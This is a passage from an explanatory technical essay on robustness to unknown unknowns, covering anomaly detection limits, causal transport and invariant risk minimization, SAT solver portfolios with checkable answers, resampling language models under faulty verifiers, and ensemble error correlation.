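Garrepalli reports that the method performs well but did not use it, because the problems studied came with no such outliers. Outliers would be easy to get for the stream survey, since anyone can photograph leaves and twigs. The method would then protect against leaves and twigs, and probably against bark. It is much less clear whether it would protect against an unfamiliar mayfly, because nothing in the practice images resembles one.

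Some researchers have tried to train without outside images. One approach trains several networks, each of which treats a different familiar category as outliers. Another uses a second network to generate artificial images that the classifier learns to reject. Both produce outliers that resemble the familiar data and are therefore hard to detect, but the designers still choose what the network trains on.

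Benchmarks can also make a detector look better than it is. In many tests of out-of-distribution detection, a closely related problem, the novel and familiar images come from different collections. A detector can then succeed by picking up differences in cameras or image processing, whereas in the survey one camera photographs everything. Garrepalli suspects that these differences make such tests easier than finding a new category within one collection, although nobody had compared the two systematically.

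### Why no detector can catch everything

An anomaly detector cannot separate two inputs that have the same features, because it gives them the same score. If a newly discovered mayfly produces the same features as a species in the 54 groups, every threshold that accepts the familiar species also accepts the new one. Any detector that accepts some inputs will miss a novel category whose members all share those inputs' features, so a claim that a detector works can apply only to some range of novelties.

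Anomaly detection has the most difficulty with novel categories that closely resemble familiar ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition (2024)* uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of classifiers to give these categories confident wrong labels. Such errors are the worst kind for the stream survey because, unlike a twig labeled as a stonefly, one kind of stonefly labeled as another would be noticed only by an expert.

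A good average score can also hide poor performance on some categories. *GHOST*, a 2025 method that models the features of each familiar category separately, presents evidence that performance can vary dramatically from one category to another. A guard with a good overall AUROC might work well for 50 of the insect groups but let through most of the unfamiliar insects that resemble the other four. If one of those four is a species that disappears when a stream is polluted, the survey could report a polluted stream as healthy.

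Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) argue that most methods train the feature extractor and the classifier together, which often produces features that adapt poorly to unknown data. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where a second training goal preserved information that training for classification alone would have lost. In 2024, Dietterich himself hoped for features learned from far broader data.

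The problem is harder to define for language models. If a company uses one to sort customers' messages into 20 categories, a message that fits none of them is novel in the same sense as the twig, and the company can test a guard on such messages. An open conversation has no list of categories. A guard could still check whether a prompt is unlike the training text, but that is only loosely related to whether the model will make an error. A strangely worded question may be easy to answer, while a question about last week's election resembles thousands of others in the training data and may get a confident but outdated answer.

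## Causal models that carry over to new settings

Dietterich's sixth idea is to use causal models. A system with a model of what causes what may still give right answers in an unfamiliar setting, whereas an anomaly detector can at best stop it from answering. Dietterich wrote in his keynote slides that "causal relations are more likely to be robust".

### Correlations and interventions

Suppose a treatment works for 80 percent of young patients and 40 percent of old ones, and three quarters of a city's patients are young. Doctors there give it to 60 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old. Out of 100 patients, 45 young and 5 old ones receive it, and it works for 36 of the young and 2 of the old, a success rate of 76 percent. If the doctors gave it to everyone, it would work for 60 young and 10 old patients, or 70 percent.

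The first figure, written $P(y \mid x)$, is a correlation. It is the probability of success $y$ among patients who happened to receive the treatment $x$. The second, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, is the effect of an intervention, where $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $x$ from outside. The two differ because age influences both who gets the treatment and how well it works. A table of correlations gives only the first figure. A causal model also records which variable influences which, so a program can cut the link from age to treatment and calculate the second.

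Dietterich claims that causal models tend to be more compact than models of correlations, can be easier to learn, and carry over better to new situations. The causal model is more compact when, for example, a disease causes three symptoms, each present or absent. A model that runs from cause to effect needs 7 probabilities, one for the disease and two for each symptom. A model that runs from the symptoms to the disease needs 15, because the symptoms are correlated and it has to cover every combination. Fewer probabilities take fewer examples to estimate, which is why he says causal models can be easier to learn.

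With one cause and one effect, a model in either direction needs three probabilities, so the causal model is no smaller, but it can be quicker to update. If only the frequency of the cause changes, one of the causal model's probabilities changes, whereas all three usually change in the reversed model. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause. All these savings depend on already knowing the direction of causation, and learning it may take more data than it saves.

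### The transport formula

Dietterich's third claim has the most mathematics behind it. He cites a 2011 paper by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim on transportability, the conditions under which a causal finding from one setting can be used in another. In their simplest case, two populations differ only in the mix of some variable $z$, such as age. With an asterisk for the new population,

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

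The formula takes the success rate for each age group from the old population and the share of each group from the new one. In a second city where only a quarter of the patients are young, it gives $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The treatment's success rate is 50 percent there, compared with 70 percent in the first city, and researchers can calculate this without running a second trial.

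To use the formula, a designer must know the new city's age mix and the treatment's effect within each age group, preferably from a randomized trial. Every age group in the new city must also appear in the first. The hardest requirement is that the cities must not differ in anything else that affects success within an age group. The designer states this assumption in a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and cannot infer it from the first city's data.

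The formula gives a wrong answer if the diagram is wrong. Suppose the first city's records contain hair colour instead of age, and all the old patients but none of the young have grey hair. The treatment then succeeds in 40 percent of grey-haired patients and 80 percent of the others. A third city has the same ages as the first, but half of its old patients dye their hair, so only one patient in eight has visibly grey hair. The formula applied to hair colour predicts 75 percent success, but the true rate is still 70 percent. The arithmetic is the same for hair colour as for age, so the designer has to know that age affects recovery and hair dye does not.

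### Learning what stays the same

Most machine-learning problems come without a causal diagram. In 2016, Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction for such cases. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and searches for sets of features $X_I$ whose relation to the outcome $Y$, $P(Y \mid X_I)$, is the same in all of them. The complete set of direct causes passes this test as long as no environment changes how those causes produce the outcome. The search is slow, since 30 features have about a billion subsets.

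A feature set that passes the test protects much as robust optimization does. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved that predicting from such a set is optimal when an adversary chooses the new setting.

Photographs need another approach, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the features as well. A network $\varphi$ turns each image into features, and a classifier $w$ labels it from those. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the goal is

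$$\min_{\varphi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \varphi) \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment. If a feature predicts the label differently in different environments, the best classifier using it would differ too, so the condition should exclude that feature. In practice, engineers replace the condition with a penalty.

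The method's best-known success is on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the experimenters labelled low or high and then coloured. Colour matches the label 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Shape matches the label 75 percent of the time in all three. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Colored Mnist With*, a list of published results, gives a test accuracy of 17.1 percent for plain training, which learns to rely on colour, and 66.9 percent for invariant risk minimization.

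An independent reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, came close to the published result, but only after much tuning, and training was unstable. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave every image the same output and was right half the time. A constant output satisfies the invariance condition perfectly because its relationship to the label cannot differ between environments. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) found that the method works better when the misleading correlation varies more widely between the training environments.

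Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) identified more serious failures in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their slides use the example of astronauts, who often appear in photographs with space in the background, though adding that background to a picture of a cow does not make the cow an astronaut.

A background can satisfy the invariance condition and still mislead a classifier. Suppose that astronaut photographs score 1 for darkness and 3 for glare in one training environment and 2 for each in another, and that other photographs have the negatives of these scores. The two scores for astronaut photographs add up to 4 in both environments, so the sum passes as an invariant feature. In a new environment where astronaut photographs score −1 for each, the sum is −2, and a classifier that uses it gets every photograph wrong. A third training environment with scores of 1 and 1 would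 have exposed the problem. To rule out every such weighted sum, designers generally need more environments than there are misleading signals, and photographs contain a great many of these signals.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can also miss the intended invariance, even on very simple problems modelled on the method's own motivating examples, and can then do worse than plain training.

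Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz helped devise invariant risk minimization, but their next paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), counted against it. They ran methods for generalizing to new environments on a common set of image benchmarks. Carefully tuned plain training had a better average than the best published competitors, even when they picked the strongest competitor for each dataset. Some of the margins were tiny. On Rotated MNIST, which tests digits at an angle missing from the training data, they report 95.9 percent for plain training on upright digits and 95.3 percent for a rival method called DIVA. None of the methods consistently beat plain training, so the finding counts against the whole family more than against causal methods in particular.

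### Sixteen tasks with known features

These tests did not show whether the idea was wrong or the algorithms had failed to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), removed most of that doubt by choosing the causes themselves. They took 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different regions or groups of people, and used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, they labelled 4 of 25 features as causal, including sex, education and past smoking. A wider set of 17 arguably causal features added others, such as obesity and diet, that diabetes can also affect. They labelled six features, including high blood pressure, as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes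 causes them.

They trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. The drop in accuracy from old domains to new ones was also significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks. It was smaller with only the causal features just for deaths in hospital, because those models predicted the more common answer every time.

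The anti-causal features alone were no better than a constant guess in the old domains, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones. Most surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks.

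As a check, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random sets of features for each task. A few outperformed the full set, but only in predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, and all of those sets left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is plainly a cause of the answer, so even this exception does not support causal predictors.

### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt claim to have shown that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, not to have refuted the theory. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test was unfair to causal features. In three of the tasks where those features fell furthest behind, many of them were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, such as place of birth and race in the income task. A true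 causal mechanism should not change, so either Nastl and Hardt had misjudged which features were causes or something unrecorded was influencing both the features and the outcome.

Given this reply, the theory still holds, but the practical case for it is weaker. If two researchers who could consult published studies and a medical practitioner cannot identify the stable causes of income or diabetes, most engineers will not do better.

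Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal predictor wins. In a simplified version,

$$y = ax + s r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is another feature, and $s$ is 1 in training but may differ in the new setting. If $r$ and the noise both have a variance of 1, a model that uses both features has an average squared error of $1 + (s-1)^2$, and one that uses only $x$ has $1 + s^2$. At $s = 1$ the errors are 1 and 2, so the full model wins. At $s = -1$ they are 5 and 2. The two models tie at $s = 0.5$, so dropping $r$ helps only after its influence has fallen by more than half. The equation generates $y$ from $r$ as well as from $x$, however, so it is odd to call $r$ non-causal. The simulation is better evidence for using stable features than for using causal ones.

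Hidden influences explain why extra features can help. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen* (2026), consider an unrecorded variable that affects both the features and the outcome and that varies between environments. Wealth might play this part for diabetes. A feature such as health insurance, which does not cause diabetes, still carries information about wealth, and a model can use it to adjust. With Nastl and Hardt's sorting of the features, Reddy and colleagues report these accuracies in percent for boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables, and for invariant risk minimization:

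| Features | Trees: old / new environments | Invariant risk minimization: old / new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 / 69.9 | 67.9 / 61.2 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 / 76.7 | 68.2 / 63.0 |
| All | 85.2 / 77.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |

Invariant risk minimization loses less accuracy in the move, but it starts so low that the trees remain ahead with every set of features.

Some results favour causal methods. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) describes a causally motivated method that was only competitive with the baselines on average but beat them all in its worst domain, where the theory predicts a benefit. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest trying causal methods on pneumonia deaths outside hospital. Hospital records made asthma look protective against pneumonia because doctors gave asthmatic patients more intensive care. A program that sent asthmatic patients home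 because of this correlation would remove the care that had kept them alive.

Causal knowledge should help with a shift as large as that one, and Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) made this point precise for linear models in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* One of their examples is a skin-cancer predictor applied to new patients with a different range of skin tones. Sun exposure and genetic predisposition are causes of the disease, so their relation to it should hold. One symptom depends on skin tone, which makes it unsafe to use. A second symptom may or may not depend on skin tone, so the designer has two candidate models, one with it and one without.

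Kostin and colleagues proved that if the designer also has $n$ labelled examples from the new patients, these can identify the better candidate when the candidates' errors differ by more than roughly $1/n$. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can do so reliably. Large shifts produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different, and after a small shift the designer may do as well without it.

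### The robust-agents theorem

The experiments show that today's causal methods seldom improve robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024) nevertheless proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that any agent that copes with a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

The agent in the theorem makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. A shift is an intervention on any of the variables in the environment, or a random mixture of such interventions, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. The theorem requires that the agent's expected utility stay within some amount $\delta$ of the best possible after every shift, that the decision not influence the environment, and that some shifts change which decision is best. For almost all environments that meet these conditions,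 an observer could use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal diagram of everything that affects the utility, along with its probabilities. The reconstruction is exact when $\delta$ is 0. For small $\delta$, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The decision whether to carry an umbrella illustrates how the proof works. An agent loses 1 point for carrying the umbrella and 4 points for getting wet, so it should carry the umbrella when the probability of rain is above a quarter. If somebody prevents rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone, the probability of rain falls from its natural value $p$ to $(1-q)p$. An agent that stops carrying the umbrella when $q$ reaches 0.5 must therefore be treating $p$ as $0.25/(1-0.5) = 0.5$.

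The observer can repeat the test while somebody sets the air pressure, and again while somebody turns a barometer's needle by hand. A robust agent's switching point moves with the pressure but not with the needle. From the agent's choices, the observer can therefore infer that pressure affects rain and that the needle, which is only correlated with rain, does not.

The theorem uses "learned" in a weak sense. It concerns what an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour under every shift, so a huge table listing the right decision for each shift would qualify. Richens and Everitt mention some evidence of richer internal models. Other researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and it represented the state of the board internally. When they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside its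 training data.

The theorem does not conflict with Nastl and Hardt's results. They tested their models on a few natural shifts, which a model can handle by using correlations that happen to hold after the shift. The theorem applies only to agents that handle interventions on every relevant variable, and none of the models they tested came close to doing that.

It also limits what a program can learn from data. Without further assumptions, a program cannot tell whether features $X$ cause labels $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, even with plenty of data from one setting. The right way to adapt to a new setting depends on which is true, so no training method can guarantee success under every shift using such data alone.

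The condition that decisions leave the environment unchanged excluded most real agents, and later work has relaxed it. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects the traffic around it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version for agents that change their environment and applied it to tasks with many steps and incomplete observations. None of this work shows how to build such an agent.

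### Causes that the diagram leaves out

Dietterich lists causal models as a defence against unknown unknowns, but the transport formula works only if the diagram correctly shows what differs between the two settings. Suppose people in the second city eat something that halves the treatment's success rate in both age groups, and the diagram omits it. The formula would still predict 50 percent when the true rate was 25 percent, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Since Dietterich promises good predictions only "as long as the causal variables are the same", causal models arguably belong with the defences against known unknowns.

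The objection is largely right, but it goes too far in one respect. The formula needs the new city's age mix but not the reason for it. The prediction is equally good whether the young left because of a war, a closed factory or something nobody has thought of. A causal model therefore protects against unmodelled events that act through its variables, but it fails when one acts directly on the outcome, as the diet does.

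A designer can also mark part of a diagram as liable to change without knowing what might change it. Kostin and colleagues do this with the symptom that skin tone affects. If the designer marks recovery itself, the transport formula no longer applies, and the second city has to collect its own data. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on the designer suspecting the right part, and if the designer marks every part, no result can be transported.

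Newer methods relax this limit but do not remove it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes agents that do not know which shift has occurred and assign probabilities to the possible shifts as they act. Each possible shift is still an intervention on a causal model that the agent already has. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) shows that a missing cause can affect the pattern of a model's errors, which can then be used to estimate how that cause affects the outcome. In the example, the diet would affect the errors only if some people in the first city also followed it.

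Richens and Everitt's theorem sets a limit on this approach. Its variables are the real causes in the environment, including any the designer has not thought of, and the agent must handle changes to every one that affects its utility. If Dietterich is right that no system can have a complete model of the world, then no system can stay close to the best possible decision under every shift.

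## Algorithm portfolios whose answers can be checked

Dietterich's seventh idea is to keep a portfolio of methods for a task instead of depending on a single model, such as a causal diagram that may be wrong. His main example is SATzilla, a program that chooses among solvers for logical satisfiability problems.

The goal in a satisfiability (SAT) problem is to find an assignment of true or false to each variable that satisfies a list of restrictions, called clauses. For example, the clauses "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c" are all satisfied when a and c are true and b is false. Anyone can confirm this by reading the clauses once. Finding such an assignment can take far longer, because the number of possible assignments doubles with every variable and reaches about a quadrillion at 50 variables. Some problems are unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment works. Engineers translate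 many practical tasks into SAT problems, including scheduling, planning and the verification of hardware and software.

### How SATzilla chooses a solver

No solver is best on every kind of problem. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, ran seven solvers on problems from earlier competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds each. Four of the seven solved these percentages:

| Solver | Random problems | Handmade problems | Industrial problems |
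|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85 | 80 | 42 |
| Kcnfs06 | 81 | 33 | 13 |
| Minisat 2.0 | 62 | 73 | 76 |
| Eureka | 40 | 59 | 84 |

Someone who simply adopted the solver with the best overall record would choose March_dl04 and fail on more than half of the industrial problems. SATzilla chooses separately for each problem. The version for handmade problems works as follows:

1. It runs March_dl04, which searches systematically, for 5 seconds. This solves 47.7 percent of the problems.
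2. It runs SAPS for 2 seconds. SAPS is a local search program, which starts from some assignment and keeps changing values to satisfy more clauses. It solves 5.3 percent of what remains.
3. It computes 48 features of the problem, which takes about 4 seconds. Some are simple counts, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. Others come from one-second trial runs of two search methods.
4. It predicts from the features how long each solver would need.
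5. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time for the rest of the 1,200 seconds. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

The first two steps solve about half of the problems. The two presolvers complement each other because a problem that is slow for one is not especially likely to be slow for the other. On problems that both could solve after those first 5 seconds, the correlation between their running times was only 0.118.

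In step 4, SATzilla predicts the logarithm of each solver's running time, since times range from milliseconds to weeks. If the predicted base-10 logarithms are 1.5 for Minisat and 2.5 for March_dl04, the predicted times are 32 and 316 seconds, so SATzilla runs Minisat. Dietterich slightly simplifies this step by describing it as a classifier that selects one of seven solvers. Xu and colleagues avoided an ordinary classifier because it would treat all wrong choices as equally bad, whether the chosen solver was one second slower than the best or ran out of time. They also kept only five of the seven solvers for handmade problems. Removing a solver can improve a portfolio because the predictions are imperfect, and SATzilla sometimes chooses a solver that does badly.

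### The result on handmade problems

Dietterich reports that SATzilla solved 92 percent of the handmade problems within the time limit, compared with 80 percent for March_dl04, the best single solver. Its average running time was about 45 percent lower. SATzilla also won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants.

Dietterich gives the size of the handmade collection as 1,490 problems, but Xu and colleagues first dropped every problem that none of their seven solvers could solve, which was about 32 percent across all three collections. They then tested SATzilla on a held-out 30 percent of the rest, so the test had fewer than 450 handmade problems. Dietterich's graph also includes an imaginary oracle that always picks the best solver. It solves 100 percent only because the unsolved problems were removed, since no portfolio can solve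 a problem that none of its solvers can solve. If the handmade collection lost the same share as the whole, SATzilla solved about 63 percent of the original problems, still ahead of March_dl04 at about 54 percent.

### Knowing when a method has succeeded

The portfolio needs a way to check answers as well as solvers with different strengths. After SAPS has run for 2 seconds, SATzilla can check whether to stop by substituting the assignment into the clauses. A bad choice of solver therefore wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer. Dietterich calls this ability "a very powerful form of metaknowledge" and notes that ensembles in machine learning lack it. If three insect classifiers give three different names to one photograph, the photograph can't be used to check which name is right in the same way, so the designer has to combine the answers by some other method, such as a vote.

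Dietterich's account fits satisfiable problems best. When a solver reports that a problem is unsatisfiable, there is no assignment to substitute into the formula as a check. SATzilla had to accept its solvers' answers on these problems without checking them, and solvers have bugs. The SAT Competition began to require proofs of unsatisfiability in some tracks in 2013 and extended the requirement to the whole main track in 2016, according to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, 2025). A proof lists the solver's deductions so that a separate program can check each one.

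The checks catch errors. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that of 64 solvers submitted to the main track, six printed assignments that did not satisfy the formula and four produced invalid proofs. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the problem, and the organizers allowed 45,000 seconds for it, nine times the limit for solving. But entrants in 2025 chose among checkers that had been formally verified, so a user can trust the result without trusting the solver.

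### What became of solver portfolios

SATzilla was successful for several years. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, noted that it regularly won competition categories, but found it hard to understand and modify. His simpler alternative finds the training problems most similar to a new one and picks a solver based on its record on them. Organizers then began to separate portfolios from other entries. SAT Challenge 2012 had a separate track for single-processor portfolios, and by 2020 the SAT Competition admitted them only to a track with few rules and no main-track awards. The competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* bans pure portfolios of solvers by different groups from every track except the one for large networks of computers. SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that handle richer logical languages, generally bans them too.

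The bans are not evidence that portfolios stopped working. Froleyks and colleagues explain that the organizers wanted people to write new solvers instead of combining old ones. They also calculated what portfolios of the 2020 entrants could have achieved on the main track's 400 problems:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best single solver, 5,000 seconds | 264 |
| Best two solvers, 2,500 seconds each | 278 |
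| Best three solvers, 1,666 seconds each | 272 |
| Best five solvers, 1,000 seconds each | 253 |
| Best schedule with unequal times, 5,000 seconds in total | 286 |
| All solvers, 5,000 seconds each | 316 |

A second solver helps even though it halves the time for the first. With five, each has too little time for the hard problems, and the portfolio does worse than the best solver alone. The figures somewhat overstate the portfolios' performance, because Froleyks and colleagues picked the combinations after seeing the results. A portfolio chosen in advance would probably have solved fewer than 286 problems.

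When many processors are available, Dietterich suggested running all the solvers at once instead of having them share time, and stopping when one succeeds. MallobSat, which won the parallel track of the 2025 SAT Competition, runs many solvers at once, but they are nearly identical. *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind the program, jokingly calls it "not a portfolio solver". Most of its threads run the same solver with different random seeds and starting values, and they share the clauses they deduce so that each can build on the others' work. Only a few threads use a different method, local search. MallobSat beat a rival by about 3 percent on the competition's time-based score.

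The group's entry still led a year later. In SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the group reports that its entry solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, while the runner-up solved 282. On 800 cores the entry solved 301 within 200 seconds, so using 25 times as many cores saved a lot of time but solved only one more problem.

Sharing clauses makes checking harder, because an error in one thread can spread to the rest. In 2020 the organizers did not require parallel solvers to produce proofs of unsatisfiability, since nobody knew an efficient way to record them. The SAtRes group has since developed a proof format that many processors can write and check together. It also entered a version of its solver that checks proofs as it runs. This version performed much worse than the main entry, perhaps partly because it used a different underlying solver, but the group has extremely high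 confidence in its answers.

### Many attempts by one language model

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different attempts at a problem. A developer can then use a checker to find one that works. This approach resembles MallobSat more than SATzilla, since the variety comes from chance rather than from different methods.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that a model has to repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 percent of them. The best single-attempt result by any system was then 43 percent. Newer models have made these percentages obsolete, but the gain from repeated attempts still matters.

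Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of attempts $k$, and they modelled it with an exponentiated power law,

$$c(k) = \exp(-a\,k^{-b}).$$

With $a = 1.84$ and $b = 0.21$, this curve passes through both of the measured points. The table compares it with what would happen if every fault were equally hard, so that each attempt had a 15.9 percent chance:

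| Attempts | Measured | Curve through the two measured points | If all faults were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10 | | 32% | 82% |
| 50 | | 44% | over 99% |
| 250 | 56% | 56% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | | 65% | over 99% |

If the faults were equally hard, five attempts would have been enough to repair more than 56 percent of them. The model needed 250 because the faults vary widely in difficulty. It could repair some almost every time and others perhaps once in hundreds of attempts. The last row is an extrapolation, and it suggests that 750 more attempts on every fault would add only about nine points.

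### How a faulty checker caps accuracy

Brown and colleagues group coding with formal proofs as fields where a program can verify answers, so more attempts directly improve performance. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, disagree about coding. Developers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A second language model often judges other kinds of answers. Both kinds of checker produce false positives, wrong answers that pass. Resampling appeals to developers because they can keep generating answers until one is correct, but with such a checker they stop at the first answer that passes, which may be wrong.

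Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability $p$, that the checker accepts every correct answer, and that it also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The developer submits the first answer that passes. The probability that this answer is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.05$, the result is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.045) \approx 0.69$. No number of attempts can raise accuracy above 69 percent:

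| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect checker | Correct, faulty checker | Wrong answer submitted, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| 50 | 99% | 69% | 31% |

The faulty checker does little harm in the first few attempts. By the fiftieth attempt, it accounts for almost all the failures, and nearly a third of the submitted answers are wrong.

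A faulty checker does the most damage on hard problems, which take many attempts. If $p$ is 0.01, a perfect checker gives a correct answer 92 percent of the time within 250 attempts, and the only drawback of making more attempts is the computing time. The faulty checker accepts an answer almost every time, but that answer is correct only 17 percent of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a developer with the faulty checker should not attempt such a problem.

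Adding a second checker whose mistakes are independent of the first one's cuts the share of wrong answers that pass to 0.25 percent and raises the ceiling in the first example from 69 to 98 percent. But two sets of tests that omit the same unusual input will accept the same faulty program. Benchmarks can hide this problem when they use the same tests to select an answer and grade it, because every false positive then counts as a success.

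A formal proof checker avoids most of this because it verifies every step of an argument instead of testing a few examples. Its false positive rate should be close to zero, and more attempts keep helping as long as the model has some chance of finding a proof.

### Routing among models

A developer with several language models must choose among them, much as SATzilla chooses among solvers. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per question and answers 60 percent correctly, while a large one costs 10 cents and answers 90 percent correctly, including every question the small one gets right. With a perfect checker, the developer can use the small model as a presolver and send only its failures to the large one. The average cost is $1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5$ cents, half the price of always using the large model, and accuracy stays at 90 percent. If the checker accepts one in ten of the wrong answers,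 the cost falls to 4.6 cents, but accuracy falls to 87 percent because some of the small model's errors never reach the large one.

Without a checker, the developer needs a router, a program that predicts from the question which model to use. This is SATzilla's fourth step without the same safeguards. When SATzilla predicts badly, the solver runs out of time and the user knows that it failed, but when a router sends a hard question to the small model, the user may get a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. A router also has to predict whether an answer will be correct, which is harder than predicting how long a solver will run and is closely related to the problem of building systems that estimate their own competence.

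### Correct answers to an incomplete problem

Dietterich lists portfolios as a defence against unknown unknowns, and in a limited sense they are, because nobody has to know in advance which problems March_dl04 will fail to solve, or why. SATzilla's learned choice may be poor on a kind of problem missing from its training set, but the presolvers do not depend on that choice, and the check works equally well on every kind of problem.

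The check tests only whether an answer solves the problem as written. If an engineer encodes the truck-loading problem with the wrong crate weight, a solver can return a plan that overloads the truck, and the checker will accept it because it satisfies the formula. More solvers would not help, since they would all work from the same formula. Unit tests have the same weakness when they leave out a situation the programmer never considered.

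Many of the uses that worried Dietterich also lack a way to check answers in time. A power company can test a proposed schedule in a simulation of its grid before adopting it, although the simulation may be incomplete. A car that has labelled a Onewheel rider as a pedestrian has no comparable formula or simulation for checking that label. It could watch whether the rider moves at walking speed, but it may already have pulled out before it can tell.

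## Ensembles of learned models and understanding a thing in several ways

An ensemble is a set of learned models whose predictions a system combines. For example, if a car cannot check its own labels in time, its designers could install five vision programs instead of one and combine their labels by vote. Ensembles are the machine-learning half of Dietterich's seventh idea. He writes that machine-learning practitioners use them wherever the amount of computation is manageable, and he adds in his keynote slides that they regularly win prediction contests. Ensembles help less the more often their members make the same mistake.

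### Why more members stop helping

Suppose $M$ programs each estimate the distance to a pedestrian. Their errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two programs have a correlation of $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average estimate then has variance

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}.$$

This is because each program's error can be split into a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The private parts differ between programs, so averaging partly cancels them, and adding programs cancels more. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If fog makes every program overestimate the distance by two metres, the average is also two metres too long. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five programs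 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, but averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.5.

Votes have the same limit. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong on 20 percent of inputs, and those that err on an input all choose the same wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three classifiers happen to err together:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

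Now suppose that half of each classifier's errors come from inputs that all five get wrong. These make up 10 percent of all inputs, and the vote is always wrong on them. On the other 90 percent, each classifier errs independently one time in nine, which makes the vote wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. The vote's overall error rate is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0115 \approx 0.110$, nearly twice as high as before.

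| Classifiers | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
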